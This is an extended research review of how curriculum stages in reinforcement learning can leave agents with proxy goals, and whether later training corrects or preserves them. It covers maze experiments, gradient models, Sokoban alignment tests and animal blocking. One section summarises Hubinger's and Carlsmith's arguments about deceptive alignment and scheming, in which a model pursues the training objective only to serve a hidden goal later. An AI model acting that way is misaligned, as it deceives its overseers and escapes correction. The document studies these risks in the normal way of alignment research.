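Suau and colleagues expect policy confounding mainly at the end of training, when the policy has settled, but a curriculum can let the policy settle at the end of every stage. They also suggest that correlations created by an early policy may leave the agent with rigid representations that are hard to recover from. They think this might cause primacy bias, in which agents that train heavily on poor early experience tend to stop improving, but they did not test this.

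Training without random disturbances is not generally harmful. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) compared agents on 60 variants of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. In games with random disturbances, agents trained without the disturbances often beat agents trained with them. The advantage tended to reverse when the two groups had explored different combinations of states and actions. However, most of these agents stored a separate value for every combination of state and action in a table. Suau and colleagues expect such agents to avoid policy confounding because, unlike neural networks, they can't learn to ignore a variable.

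## The view that harder stages correct early proxies

Someone who trains agents in stages can accept that easy stages teach proxies and still not worry much, because training continues after the easy stage. Once a later stage moves the cheese out of the corner, a mouse that looks for cheese gets more reward than one that heads for the corner, and reinforcement learning moves policies towards whatever gets more reward. On this view, a proxy lasts only while following it gets as much reward as pursuing the intended goal.

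Without easy stages, an agent may also fail to learn the task at all. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a small language model star-shaped graphs with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model had to write out the path from the centre to a given end point, and it earned reward only if the whole path was correct. Before training, it never produced a correct path. Ordinary reinforcement learning left its success rate at zero, as did three newer methods intended for such cases. The model learned the task with the same ordinary algorithm once half of the training graphs had only five branches of five nodes. Designers may therefore have to choose between an agent with a proxy, which later levels can correct, and an agent that can't do the task.

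### Routes and gaits that later stages changed

Liu and David's burning forest experiment supports both parts of this argument, up to a point. Their full curriculum had six layouts of increasing difficulty, with 50,000 training steps on each. Shorter versions left out one or more of the easiest layouts. Agents that first trained on at least two easier layouts reached the goal in 100 per cent of test episodes on the hardest one. A single easier layout was not enough, and neither were 300,000 steps on the hardest layout alone. The two-layout curriculum had only 100,000 training steps in total, but that is probably not why it failed, because the full curriculum still reached 100 per cent when cut to 10,000 steps per layout, or 60,000 in total.

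Liu and David also trained agents on each of the five easier layouts separately. On the hardest layout, these agents had an average return of −1, the penalty for driving into a fire. A route that was safe in one layout led into a fire in another. The curriculum agents had to unlearn such routes, so the later stages did correct something the earlier ones had taught. These agents' accumulated reward stopped growing for a while at each change of layout, and the plateaus were longer when the curriculum had fewer intermediate layouts.

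The harder stages corrected a route, though. Because the goal never moved, an agent that had learned to drive to the goal's corner would score the same 100 per cent as one that had learned to look for the goal. Success on the final task shows that the agent can cross the hardest forest, but not which of the two it learned to do.

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) gives an example in which the harder stage clearly made the difference. The POET system generates obstacle courses and trains a simulated two-legged walker on each. On flat ground, one walker learned to move forward without fully standing up. The system then copied it to a course with small stumps, where it often stumbled. After several hundred more rounds of training, it had learned to stand up and jump over them. This upright walker was then copied back to the flat course, where it kept improving and reached a score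 of 349. The original walker, left on flat ground for 3,000 rounds, kept its crouch and reached 309.

More training on the easy course left the crouch in place, but training on a harder course removed it. The crouch was not a proxy in the strict sense, since it earned less than walking upright even on flat ground. Training directly on hard courses did much worse. On three courses that POET had generated and solved, the best of five runs from scratch on each scored between 13.6 and 39.6, where 230 counts as success. Those walkers learned to stop in front of obstacles, which avoided the 100-point penalty for falling. An ordinary step-by-step curriculum from flat ground to the target course often worked for the easiest of the generated courses, but not for the harder ones.

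Both studies made training more random again whenever the agent moved to a new stage, which a curriculum need not do. Liu and David made the fire engine's actions completely random again at the start of each layout and then gradually reduced the randomness. POET's training method tries out random changes to the walker's network, and it went back to its largest changes whenever a walker moved to a new course. Neither study tested whether the agents would have adapted without the added randomness.

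### Learning to leave the trees standing

Shah and colleagues describe a correction in which nobody restarted the exploration or designed any stages. In their Tree Gridworld, an agent on a ten-by-ten grid gets a reward of 1 for each tree it chops down. The grid starts with ten trees, which is also the maximum. Trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. With n trees left, the chance of a new one at each step is

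0.3 × ln(1 + n) / ln(11)

which is about 29 per cent with nine trees and 9 per cent with one. With no trees it would be zero, so Shah and colleagues set a minimum of one in a million. There are no episodes and the grid never resets, so the best policy is to chop less when trees are scarce.

At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so the grid was usually full. Its lack of skill acted as a simplified stage, because while trees were plentiful, any improvement in chopping brought more reward, and "chop as fast as possible" fitted the agent's experience as well as "chop sustainably". Once it became skilful, it kept chopping when only a few trees remained, and it cut down every tree in most of the 256 copies of the grid it was training on at once. After a long period of almost no reward, the agent learned to leave the trees alone when only one to three were standing, and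 both the trees and the reward recovered. By the end, it held back with up to six trees and chopped readily only with seven or more. Shah and colleagues plot a single run but saw the same pattern with other random seeds.

Here continued training changed a strategy that Shah and colleagues count as a misgeneralized goal, with no change to the reward function. The recovery depended on the minimum regrowth rate. When they set it to zero, the agent still cut down all the trees and never recovered. Every strategy earns 0 on a bare grid where nothing grows, so no experience favours restraint. With a one-in-a-million chance of regrowth at each step, 256 bare grids produce a tree about every 4,000 steps, and the agent can learn from what happens next.

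### How long correction takes

A simple model illustrates what the speed of correction depends on, though it does not describe any particular agent. Suppose that in distinguishing levels the agent pursues the intended goal with probability q and the proxy with probability 1 − q. Let a be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, D the extra reward that the intended goal earns in them, and r the learning rate. Both goals earn the same reward in all other levels, so the expected return is a constant plus aDq.

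Training usually adjusts the scores behind a probability and not the probability itself. Here the score is the log-odds, θ = ln(q/(1 − q)), and a small change in θ changes q by q(1 − q) times as much. Following the gradient of the expected return therefore gives

dθ/dt = r a D q(1 − q)

This is a special case of a standard result. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) start from an update in which each action's score changes in proportion to its probability multiplied by how much better than average it does. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) derive the same factor q(1 − q) for a choice between two actions.

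To find the time T that the agent needs to get from a starting value q₀ to one half, we can rewrite 1/(q(1 − q)) as 2 + e^θ + e^(−θ) and integrate over θ:

T = [1/q₀ − 1/(1 − q₀) + 2 ln((1 − q₀)/q₀)] / (r a D)

In units of 1/(raD), the correction time is about 13 for q₀ = 0.1 and 108 for q₀ = 0.01. For small q₀ the first term dominates, so a proxy that is ten times as entrenched takes nearly ten times as long to correct. Halving the share of distinguishing levels doubles the time.

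Correction is slow because the agent rarely tries the intended goal. If training compares each result with the average for distinguishing levels, attempts at the intended goal produce a fraction 1 − q of the total correction. With q = 0.01, 1 per cent of the attempts produce 99 per cent of the correction. It is therefore slightly misleading to say that lost reward corrects the proxy. A mouse that reaches an empty corner has done about as well as it usually does in such levels, so it learns mostly from the rare occasions when it goes the other way and finds the cheese.

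If q is 0, correction never starts. In this model q never reaches exactly 0, but a small enough q may have the same effect in a finite training run. Suppose a later stage has 10,000 levels, 1,000 of which are distinguishing, and q is 0.00001. The agent then has about a 1 per cent chance of trying the intended goal even once.

Even when reward gives the agent nothing to learn from, other parts of training can change its policy. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a language model on 190 mathematics problems that a model had solved in all of 512 attempts or in none. The updates came mainly from a penalty for moving away from a reference version of the model. If that reference were the model from the end of an easy stage, the penalty would help preserve the proxy learned in that stage.

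The algorithm causes some of the delay. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) had a learner play matching pennies, where it wins by choosing the same side of a coin as its opponent. The opponent played heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails after that. This is harsher than an ordinary proxy, because tails, the right choice later, lost during the first stage. A standard policy gradient learner was slow to switch to tails. When the researchers added a third action that always lost, the learner's total shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game. The shortfall of Hedge, an older algorithm that adds up the payoffs of each action, stayed constant.

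Hennes and colleagues trace the problem to the extra factor of the action's own probability and remove that factor with a one-line change to the update. In the model above, the log-odds would then rise at the constant rate raD, and getting from q₀ = 0.01 to one half would take 4.6 units instead of 108. But their learner saw the payoff of every action in each round, including those it didn't choose. An agent in a maze sees only what its own path earned, so it still has to try the alternative.

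### Making the agent try the alternative

The simplest remedy is to make some choices at random. Schaul and colleagues show that if 10 per cent of actions are random, learning no longer stops at q = 0. Another remedy is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the policy's choices spread out. In the model, a bonus with weight w changes D to D − wθ in the equation for dθ/dt. Since θ is negative while the proxy dominates, the extra term speeds up the correction.

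The table gives the time to reach q = 0.5 in units of 1/(raD). The random choices pick either goal with equal probability, and the bonus has weight D/10. The last row is for supervised learning, where Schaul and colleagues show that the factor is 1 − q instead of q(1 − q).

| Training method | From q₀ = 0.1 | From q₀ = 0.01 | From q₀ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 13 | 108 | 1,013 |
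| With an entropy bonus | 12 | 81 | 641 |
| With 10 per cent random choices | 11 | 42 | 86 |
| Supervised learning | 3 | 6 | 8 |

Random choices help most when the proxy is most entrenched. The entropy bonus helps less then, because the factor q(1 − q) is still there, and it is more useful for preventing q from becoming tiny. The bonus also biases the final policy. With a weight of D/2, for instance, training would settle at q = 0.88, and the agent would still pursue the proxy 12 per cent of the time. *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs* (2024) notes this bias and proposes reducing the bonus in stages. In its experiments, the bonus made training more robust to bad starting policies.

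Supervised learning is fast because a labelled example supplies the right answer whether or not the network would have tried it. Evidence that fine-tuning can overwrite an image classifier's bias may therefore understate how hard it is to correct an agent that learns from reward.

The figures for random choices are also too optimistic for agents in mazes. The model lets the agent choose a whole goal at random, while real exploration usually randomises single steps. Suppose that reaching the moved cheese takes five particular steps that the policy would never take. If 10 per cent of steps are random and there are four directions, the chance of taking all five in a row is 0.025⁵, or about one in a hundred million. An entropy bonus also normally rewards varied actions rather than varied goals. While the cheese is still in the corner, reaching the corner and reaching the cheese require the same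 moves, so the bonus makes those moves less certain without teaching the mouse to look for cheese elsewhere.

### What the model leaves out

The model has a single decision with two options, but with a third option, the chance of pursuing the intended goal can fall before it rises. Mei and colleagues give an example with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, which we can read as the intended goal, a good proxy and aimless wandering. They compare two starting policies that both wander 94 per cent of the time. The first chooses the best option 5 per cent of the time and the second-best 1 per cent, and it soon approaches the best policy. The second has these figures reversed, and Mei and colleagues call it a bad start. By their criterion, the best option's probability is certain to keep rising only once it is at least four times that of wandering. An agent that is still clumsy at the start of a harder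 stage might therefore improve at first by getting better at the proxy.

Convergence can be far slower on longer tasks. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs an environment in which the number of updates needed grows at least exponentially with the number of states and with how far ahead rewards matter. This environment is a worst case, and convergence may be much faster in ordinary mazes.

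The model also treats the non-distinguishing levels as neutral. But a neural network uses the same weights for all levels, and Schaul and colleagues show that when parts of a task share weights, progress on one can lower performance on another. The second part then has a low success rate, so it is slow to learn even after the first is finished. They add that choosing tasks by recent learning progress, as some automatic curricula do, makes this worse. Sharing weights can also help if what the agent learns about cheese in one maze carries over to others.

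Finally, the model assumes that an agent can achieve the intended goal if it tries. Prakash and Buvanesh found that this assumption can fail even when training includes the harder levels from the start. In a single stage, they trained a model on equal numbers of hard graphs, which had ten branches of ten nodes, and much easier ones. When the easy graphs had only two branches, the trained model often explored just two branches before it answered, even on the hard graphs. When the easy graphs had five branches of only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly and showed no sign of backtracking on the hard graphs. In both cases, the average training reward levelled off at around 0.5, because the trained model solved the easy half and kept using the shortcut on the hard half, where it failed.

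Prakash and Buvanesh then trained on both kinds of easy graph, the graphs with five branches of five nodes each, and the original hard graphs, in equal parts. The model learned to solve all four kinds. They think the graphs of intermediate difficulty were responsible. On those graphs, checking only two branches often fails, but a full search is short enough that the model sometimes completes it and earns the reward.

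## The view that early goals persist and hinder new ones

An agent can master a later stage of training and still keep a goal from an earlier one. For example, a mouse first trained with cheese always in the corner may still value the corner after it learns to fetch the cheese from anywhere, and its score in the later stage may not reveal this. If early goals persist in this way, later training starts from the old goal and may teach less of the new one than it would have taught an untrained agent.

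### Replacing a goal or building on it

*Sticky goals* (Hubinger, 2022) discusses what happens to an agent's old goal when training starts to reward something else. Training could replace the old goal with the new one, or it could leave the old goal in place and teach the agent that pursuing the new objective is a useful way to achieve it. Both agents would behave alike during the new training.

Hubinger is mainly concerned with models that understand their own training. Such a model might pursue the training objective only to help it achieve a proxy goal later, which is known as deceptive alignment. He considers it unclear whether gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights, would favour this outcome or replace the proxy. But he suggests that a complex objective makes deception more likely, because building the objective itself into the model gets harder as the objective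 becomes more complex, while turning a proxy into a long-term goal seems about equally hard for any objective. A commenter objected that a deceptive model also has to work out what the objective is, so complexity makes its task harder too.

To measure stickiness, Hubinger proposes training an agent in Minecraft to build houses out of diamond in one area. Further training alternates between two phases. In one, the agent earns reward for collecting diamonds but cannot enter the building area. In the other, it earns no reward and can act freely. If it goes back to building diamond houses, the old goal has survived. The experimenter may have to stop the agent from gathering diamonds in the unrewarded phase, because an agent that keeps gathering them could have either goal.

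He also describes a version for language models, in which a model first learns to imitate users of the message board 4chan and then learns to write comments that a classifier cannot distinguish from those on a Reddit politics forum. The model might end up imitating an ordinary Reddit user, or a 4chan user posting on Reddit.

One commenter expected to be willing to bet 10 to 1 against stickiness in the Minecraft experiment, depending on the setup, and predicted that the agent would fail to build houses more than about 90 per cent of the time. Another concern in the discussion was that a lack of houses would reveal little about goals in particular if nothing at all survived the second round of training, so the experiment should first show that some skill survives. Commenters also doubted that such an agent could reason well enough about means and ends to keep an old goal by pursuing a new one.

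*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines an extreme form of persistence, in which a model's goals stop changing once it pursues reward as a means to them. The argument is that the model already aims at reward, so training can only improve its skills. Carlsmith doubts that goals and skills separate so neatly. He imagines an altruist who stacks bricks for a million years in return for a fortune to give away, while a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to reinforce good stacking. The altruist might well come to love bricks. Carlsmith also reports Katja Grace's point that if many goals would lead a model to seek reward equally well, the reward does not stop the model's goal from drifting among them.

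### Training on two goals in sequence

Brown and Young studied a simpler kind of persistence, which doesn't require an agent to understand its training. Their agents moved through eight-by-eight mazes, with a new maze in every episode. The agent and a goal object, such as a red cross, started in random free cells, so location could not serve as a proxy. Reaching the object gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode. Each step that didn't reach it gave a reward of -0.1, and an episode lasted at most 200 steps.

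The goal object was a cross, diamond, plus or ring, in black, red or blue. Its shape and color stayed the same throughout a stage of 3 million training steps. An agent trained on red crosses could therefore succeed by looking for red things, for crosses, or for some mixture of the two, much as the mouse could succeed by heading for the corner or the cheese.

Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 possible objects. They then trained copies of each agent on each of the eight red or black objects, which produced 96 two-stage agents. They left out blue as a second colour because red and blue each occupy one colour channel, so the results should mirror each other. The main analysis covers these 108 agents. To study training with distractors, which are second objects in the maze that don't affect the reward, they added 190 more agents, for a total of 298.

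After training, Brown and Young tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had a new colour or shape. They ran 100 episodes for each pair and recorded which object the agent reached first, if it reached either.

Training did not determine how the main 108 agents should choose between two objects, so their choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young tested this by giving each object a score using Elo, the chess rating system, in which the chance of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Excluding near-ties, scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in the remaining pairs with 89.73 per cent accuracy. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, so averaging the scores of all red objects, for example, gives a measure of how much an agent values red.

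Shape generally influenced these preferences more than colour did. The cross had the strongest effect, and black, also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. In the earlier experiment with lines and gems, agents mostly followed colour instead, so the ranking probably depends on the particular images and network.

### What the first goal left behind

An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on red crosses. Brown and Young found the same pattern across the two-stage agents by comparing agents whose training differed only in whether the first goal had a certain feature. Agents valued the feature much more if it had appeared in the first stage, even though it played no part in the second.

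This leftover preference did not stop the agents from learning the second task. Their reward often dropped when the goal changed, but it recovered quickly. Earlier training can even make a new goal easier to learn. *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers whether a first goal would bias an agent against a second one. After training on one goal, its agent learned another in about 21 per cent fewer episodes than an agent that started from scratch, probably because a separate low-level policy for carrying out subgoals kept useful skills. The experiment measured reward, not leftover preferences, so it does not rule out that the agent also kept a preference for the old goal.

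When the two goals shared a feature, the agent generally came to value that feature more, and it learned to value the new feature less than it otherwise would have. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. For some pairs of goals, reward did not drop when the stage changed, because the agent already pursued anything with the shared feature. Such an agent has little to gain from learning about the new shape.

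Neural networks often become worse at learning anything new after long training, an effect called loss of plasticity. Brown and Young note that their results are consistent with this effect. However, a general loss of plasticity would not explain why agents first trained on red diamonds learned less about crosses than agents whose first goal shared no feature with the red cross. Both groups had trained for the same number of steps before they saw a cross, so the shared feature must have made the difference.

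The order of the stages can therefore matter. When two goals shared a feature, agents often valued the cross shape much less if it belonged to the second goal than if it belonged to the first. When the goals shared no features, Brown and Young found no strong order effects. This comparison uses fewer agents than the others because no agent had a blue second goal. Only 28 pairs of different goals were available in both orders, and 16 of those pairs shared a feature.

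### Training as repeated projection

Brown and Young explain these effects with a small model. A list f records an object's features, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each it lacks. The agent's preferences come from a list of weights w. A matrix S describes how salient each feature is and how much training on one feature affects another. The object's value is f·Sw, the sum of the values of its colour and shape.

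When an object is alone in a maze, the model agent reaches it with probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where v is the object's value. Training increases q, but it also includes an entropy bonus with weight τ. The gradient for the weights is

(1 − τv) q(1 − q) Sᵀf

where Sᵀ is the transpose of S. The factor q(1 − q) is the same one that slows the correction of an entrenched policy. Two other features of the gradient explain persistence. It always points along Sᵀf, so training on one object can change the weights in only one direction. And it becomes zero when v reaches 1/τ, so training stops once the object is valuable enough. If V is this target value and w₀ the weights at the start of the stage, the weights at the end are

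w = w₀ + [(V − f·Sw₀) / |Sᵀf|²] Sᵀf

In geometric terms, each stage projects the weights onto the set of weights that give the current goal a value of V. It makes the smallest change that reaches this value and leaves everything else as it was.

In the cheese example, let the features be (corner, cheese), with w₀ = (0, 0) and V = 4. Let S be the identity matrix, which makes the features equally salient and independent. In the first stage the cheese is in the corner, so f = (1, 1). Training divides the shortfall of 4 equally between the two features, and the weights become (2, 2). In the second stage the cheese is somewhere else, so f = (0, 1). The cheese alone has a value of 2, so training adds the missing 2 to its weight. The weights become (2, 4), and the corner keeps its value.

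In the reverse order, the mouse trains first with the cheese elsewhere, which gives weights of (0, 4). When the cheese then moves to the corner, its total value is 0 + 4, which already meets the target, so the weights don't change. Both sequences contain the same training, but only one leaves the mouse with a preference for the corner, which makes this a simple example of path dependence.

If the designer goes back to the first stage after reaching (2, 4), the cheese in the corner has a value of 6. This is above the target, so training lowers both weights by 1 and gives (1, 3). Training again with the cheese elsewhere gives (1, 4). Each further round halves the corner's weight, so in this model, alternating between the stages gradually removes the proxy. This depends on the entropy bonus, because nothing else lowers the weights when the value is too high.

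Brown and Young tested colours and shapes, not locations, so the corner example only illustrates their formula. Their fitted model can roughly estimate the size of the effects for the objects they did test. They fitted τ, S and a common starting weight to the choices of all 298 agents. The fitted τ is 0.698, which makes V about 1.43. With these numbers, the formula gives the following values for each feature.

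| Training sequence | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | −0.19 | −1.05 | −0.75 | 1.63 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | −0.12 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 1.55 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.15 | −1.07 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.13 | −1.12 | 0.30 | 1.30 |

When the agent trains on blue diamonds first, the final value of blue rises from −1.05 to 0.66, and what the agent learns about crosses barely changes. When it trains on red diamonds first, the final value of crosses falls from 1.63 to 0.28. Reversing the order of those two stages raises the value of crosses back to 1.30.

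The leftover values are large enough to affect behaviour. If the agent that trained on blue diamonds and then red crosses has to choose between the two, the model predicts that it will go to the blue diamond 38 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for an agent that trained only on red crosses. These predictions come from an imperfect model. Across all the agents, it correctly identified the preferred object in 87.71 per cent of pairs that were not near-ties.

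### Blocking in animal learning

Psychologists have known for decades of a similar effect in animals, which Kamin called blocking. *Selectivity in associative learning* describes his original experiment. Kamin first paired a white noise with an electric shock until rats feared the noise. He then presented the noise together with a light, again followed by the shock. The rats learned little about the light, although it predicted the shock as reliably as the noise did.

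Rescorla and Wagner later proposed a rule that accounts for it. As *How common is a common error term?* sets it out, the change in a cue's strength on each trial is

α × β × (λ − total strength of all cues present)

where α and β are learning rates for the cue and the outcome, and λ is the most conditioning that the outcome can support. The difference in brackets is the prediction error. Gershman (2015), in *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, explains that the noise already predicts the shock, so there is no error left from which the animal could learn about the light.

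Brown and Young point out that the Rescorla-Wagner model resembles their own. If all cues are equally salient, repeating the Rescorla-Wagner update leads to the same weights as the projection formula, with λ in place of V, so the formula also produces blocking. Suppose that in the first stage the reward is in the corner without any cheese, which gives weights of (4, 0). The designer then adds cheese in the same corner. The corner already has the full value of 4, so the mouse learns nothing about the cheese. A curriculum that starts with bare rooms and adds the goal object later could have this effect.

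The halving of the corner's weight also has a counterpart in animals. When two cues that each predict a reward on their own are presented together, but followed by the same single reward, animals come to respond less to both. Gershman explains that the animal expects more than it gets, so the prediction error is negative.

The cheese example differs from Kamin's experiment in the order of its stages. The mouse first learns about the corner and the cheese together, then about the cheese alone. Psychologists call this design backward blocking. The Rescorla-Wagner rule updates only the strengths of cues that are present, so it predicts that the corner will keep its strength while the mouse learns about the cheese. Contrary to this prediction, people and animals often respond less to the absent cue once they learn that the other cue predicts the outcome by itself.

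*Forward and backward blocking in statistical learning* (Nazlı, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) tested both forward and backward blocking in people who saw pairs of images and sorted the second image of each pair as electronic or not. Nobody told them that the first image predicted the second, but they answered faster when the expected image appeared. They showed backward blocking but not the forward blocking that Kamin found.

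Gershman shows how a learner could revise the weight of an absent cue. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating unknown quantities, tracks its uncertainty about each weight and how the errors in different weights are related. After the first stage of the cheese example, it would estimate (2, 2) and record that if one estimate is too low, the other must be too high. When the second stage shows that the cheese is worth 4, the filter lowers the corner's weight to 0. If the rewards contain no noise and the weights don't change over time, it ends at (0, 4) whichever stage comes first. The order effects in Brown and Young's mazes suggest that their agents did not learn this way.

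Evidence about blocking in animals is mixed. *Selectivity in associative learning* lists many replications, including some in spatial learning, while *Application of a Prediction Error Theory to Pavlovian Conditioning in an Insect* notes that some researchers had trouble reproducing the effect in rats. *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning* found no blocking in adults who navigated a virtual water maze with equidistant landmarks.

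*Interactions of spatial strategies producing generalization gradient and blocking* (Dollé, Chavarriaga and colleagues, 2018) describes a rat experiment that closely resembles the example of the cheese in the corner. Rats learned to swim to a platform that stayed in one place and usually had a visible marker. The experimenters then moved the marked platform to the opposite side of the pool. About half of the healthy rats swam straight to the marker, while the others went to the old location first and then to the platform. Training had required the rats to learn the location, because the experimenters had hidden the marker on some earlier trials.

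Dollé and colleagues could reproduce spatial blocking only with a model that combined two navigation systems, one that follows visible cues and one that plans routes on a learned map. A single error-correcting rule may therefore be too simple for navigation, even where it fits preferences for colours and shapes.

### How much depends on the order

Brown and Young compared their model with simpler versions to see which parts of an agent's training history mattered. They measured the average mismatch between predicted and actual choices, so lower scores are better. Random guessing scored 0.3679, a version that considered only the last stage scored 0.2041, and the full model scored 0.1513. The first stage therefore affected the final preferences. However, a version that included both stages but ignored their order scored 0.1534, almost as well as the full model.

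An early goal can persist without path dependence. For example, an agent trained on blue diamonds and red crosses may end up valuing all four features (blue, red, diamond and cross) regardless of which objects it trained on first. The evidence that training order matters is weaker than the evidence that early goals persist.

The small difference of 0.0021 probably understates how much order matters in the cases relevant to proxies. The average includes one-stage agents, for which order is irrelevant. Of the 96 two-stage agents in the main analysis, 48 had two goals with no feature in common and 8 trained on the same object twice, so order effects would mainly appear in the remaining 40. The cheese example belongs with these 40 because both stages reward the mouse for reaching cheese. The gap was also wider when Brown and Young fitted the models to one-stage agents and predicted the choices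 of two-stage agents. In that test, the full model scored 0.1851 and the order-blind version 0.2018.

Each training sequence was run with only one random seed, although earlier work on lines and gems found that agents with different seeds could have opposite preferences after the same training. Brown and Young argue that the many related training sequences partly make up for this. That helps with averages, but not with individual cases such as the agent that kept its preference for blue diamonds. The results are also limited to agents trained with PPO and the same kind of convolutional network, in one type of maze and with at most two training stages.

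Brown and Young mention evidence that networks sometimes abandon shortcuts after very long training, and they think early values might then matter less. Their model cannot represent this, because in it a weight that the current goal doesn't affect stays the same however long training runs. In a real network, such a weight might drift or shrink, much as Carlsmith suggests a goal could drift when its content doesn't affect performance.

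### When the old goal stays in view

In the main analysis, mazes in the second stage contained only the new goal object. An agent that still valued blue diamonds never encountered one while it trained on red crosses, so the old preference never reduced its reward. Every second-stage level was therefore non-distinguishing with respect to that preference. The results show that a goal can survive later training that doesn't penalize it, but not that it would survive in levels where pursuing it loses reward.

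The corner of a maze is different because it is still there after the cheese moves. For mazes with a distractor, Brown and Young derive a separate update that raises the value of the goal and lowers that of the distractor. If we treat the empty corner as a distractor and apply this update from the weights (2, 2), training ends at about (0.07, 4.7) instead of (2, 4). With the cheese elsewhere, the mouse would then go to the corner about 1 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent if the corner had kept its weight of 2.

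So the model behind the evidence for persistence also predicts that a later stage can remove a proxy, as long as the proxy competes with the intended goal in that stage. The actual correction might be weaker than the calculated one, because in the model, visiting the distractor means failing to reach the goal, whereas a mouse that passes through an empty corner on its way to the cheese only loses a little time.

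In Hubinger's Minecraft proposal, as in the mazes without distractors, the agent's old goal never reduces its reward, because the agent cannot enter the area where it used to build while it is being rewarded for diamonds. Leaving that area open would be a harder test of whether the old goal persists, because using diamonds to build a house would take time the agent could have used to collect more.

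## The view that the choice of simplification decides the outcome

The arguments about correction and persistence concern what later training does to the agent after a fixed easy stage, but the designer chooses that stage. If a simplification leaves the right decision in every situation unchanged, what the agent learns from it should also hold in the full task. Otherwise, the agent learns something that later stages have to undo. On this view, the designer's main job is to tell these cases apart before training starts.

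### What makes an easier task aligned

Li and colleagues devised a test for this. They represent a task as a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first helps to determine the second. The diagram can include unobserved confounders, hidden variables that affect several others. In their version of Sokoban, one such variable affects both the box's colour and the reward.

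The designer makes an easier version of the full task, called the source task, by changing how some variables get their values. The source task is causally aligned for a set of decisions if the best policies for the source task and the full task make those decisions the same way in every situation that arises in both.

To check this without solving either task, Li and colleagues add a marker τ to the diagram, with an arrow to each variable that the designer has changed. Let X be one of the agent's actions, S what the agent observes beforehand, and Y the rewards that X can affect. The source task is aligned if, for every action in the set,

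τ ⊥ Y | X, S

The symbol ⊥ means "independent of". Once we know what the agent saw and did, knowing whether the designer edited the task must not change our prediction of the later rewards. We can check this from the arrows alone, using a standard procedure.

Moving the starting positions in Sokoban passes the test because, given where the agent and the box are now, later rewards don't depend on where they started. Fixing the box's colour fails because the agent sees and does the same thing in both versions but should expect different rewards. Pushing a yellow box into the goal earns 10 in the full game and −5 on average when every box is yellow.

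An edit that fails the test can still be harmless. If the penalty for a wrong push were 1 instead of 10, pushing the always-yellow box would earn ¼ × 10 − ¾ × 1 = 1.75 on average. The expected reward would still differ from that in the full game, but pushing a yellow box would be the right choice in both versions.

### Choosing and ordering the stages

Li and colleagues' algorithm checks the variables one at a time and keeps those that the designer can edit without failing the test. The order of checking doesn't affect the result. An ordinary curriculum generator can then create easier tasks by changing only the variables the algorithm kept.

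Training on one aligned stage can still undo what an agent learned on another, because a stage may be aligned for some decisions and not others. Li and colleagues give an example with two decisions per episode. The first stage teaches the right rule for the first decision and the wrong one for the second, and the second stage does the reverse. An agent that fully learns the first stage earns 0.55 on average in the full task. After the second stage, its average falls to 0.5, although the best policy would earn 0.95. Alternating between the stages doesn't help, because each one overwrites what the agent learned from the other.

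To prevent this, they require each stage to be aligned for all the decisions that earlier stages covered. Their algorithm starts with the last decision of the episode and works backwards. In Sokoban, this means starting with the agent and the box near the goal. Designers usually work backwards because rewards are sparse, but here it also protects what the agent has already learned.

Li and colleagues tested four automatic curriculum generators on Sokoban and two versions of a game called Button Maze, with five random seeds each. In Button Maze, the agent should press a button before it enters the goal. Until it does, the goal flashes red and green at random, and entering it brings a reward only 20 per cent of the time. After the button is pressed, the goal turns green and entering it brings a reward. When the generators could change the goal's colour, the agents failed to learn the game.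 When the algorithm ruled out such changes, agents learned the game with all four generators and did better than agents trained directly on the full game.

Without this restriction, 66 to 69 per cent of the generated Sokoban tasks and 87 to 90 per cent of the tasks in the grid version of Button Maze were misaligned. A rough calculation shows why the remaining third of the Sokoban tasks may not have been enough. Suppose a third of the tasks leave the colour alone, a third make the box always yellow, and a third make it always blue. If all tasks offer the same number of chances to push, only one in five chances to push a yellow box comes from a task with the original colours. That push earns 10 and the other four earn an average of −5 each, so pushing a yellow box earns an average of (10 − 20)/5 = −2.

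Li and colleagues designed these games so that changing the colour would mislead the agent. The experiments show how much damage a bad simplification can do, but not how often ordinary simplifications are bad.

### Four ways to make a maze easier

Suppose the full task is a maze with many walls and cheese in a random place, and the mouse can see the whole maze. The table compares four ways to make the task easier. The entries follow from the rules of the task and are not experimental results.

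| Simplification | Cues that are enough | Cues that are not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The cheese moves, but the mouse starts a few steps from it | Usually the direction of the cheese | The corner |
| The cheese is always in the corner | The corner and the walls | A fixed direction of travel |
| The cheese is always in the corner and the mouse starts nearby | The corner; often a fixed sequence of moves | The direction of the cheese, where a wall is in the way |
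| The cheese moves, but there are no walls | The direction of the cheese | The corner |

Shortening the distance while moving the cheese prevents the mouse from relying on the corner, but the mouse may learn to head straight for the cheese instead of planning a route. Removing the walls has the same drawback. In both cases, the full maze should expose the shortcut, because a mouse that runs into a wall loses reward. But a mouse that learned to go to the corner loses no reward when the designer adds walls and leaves the cheese there.

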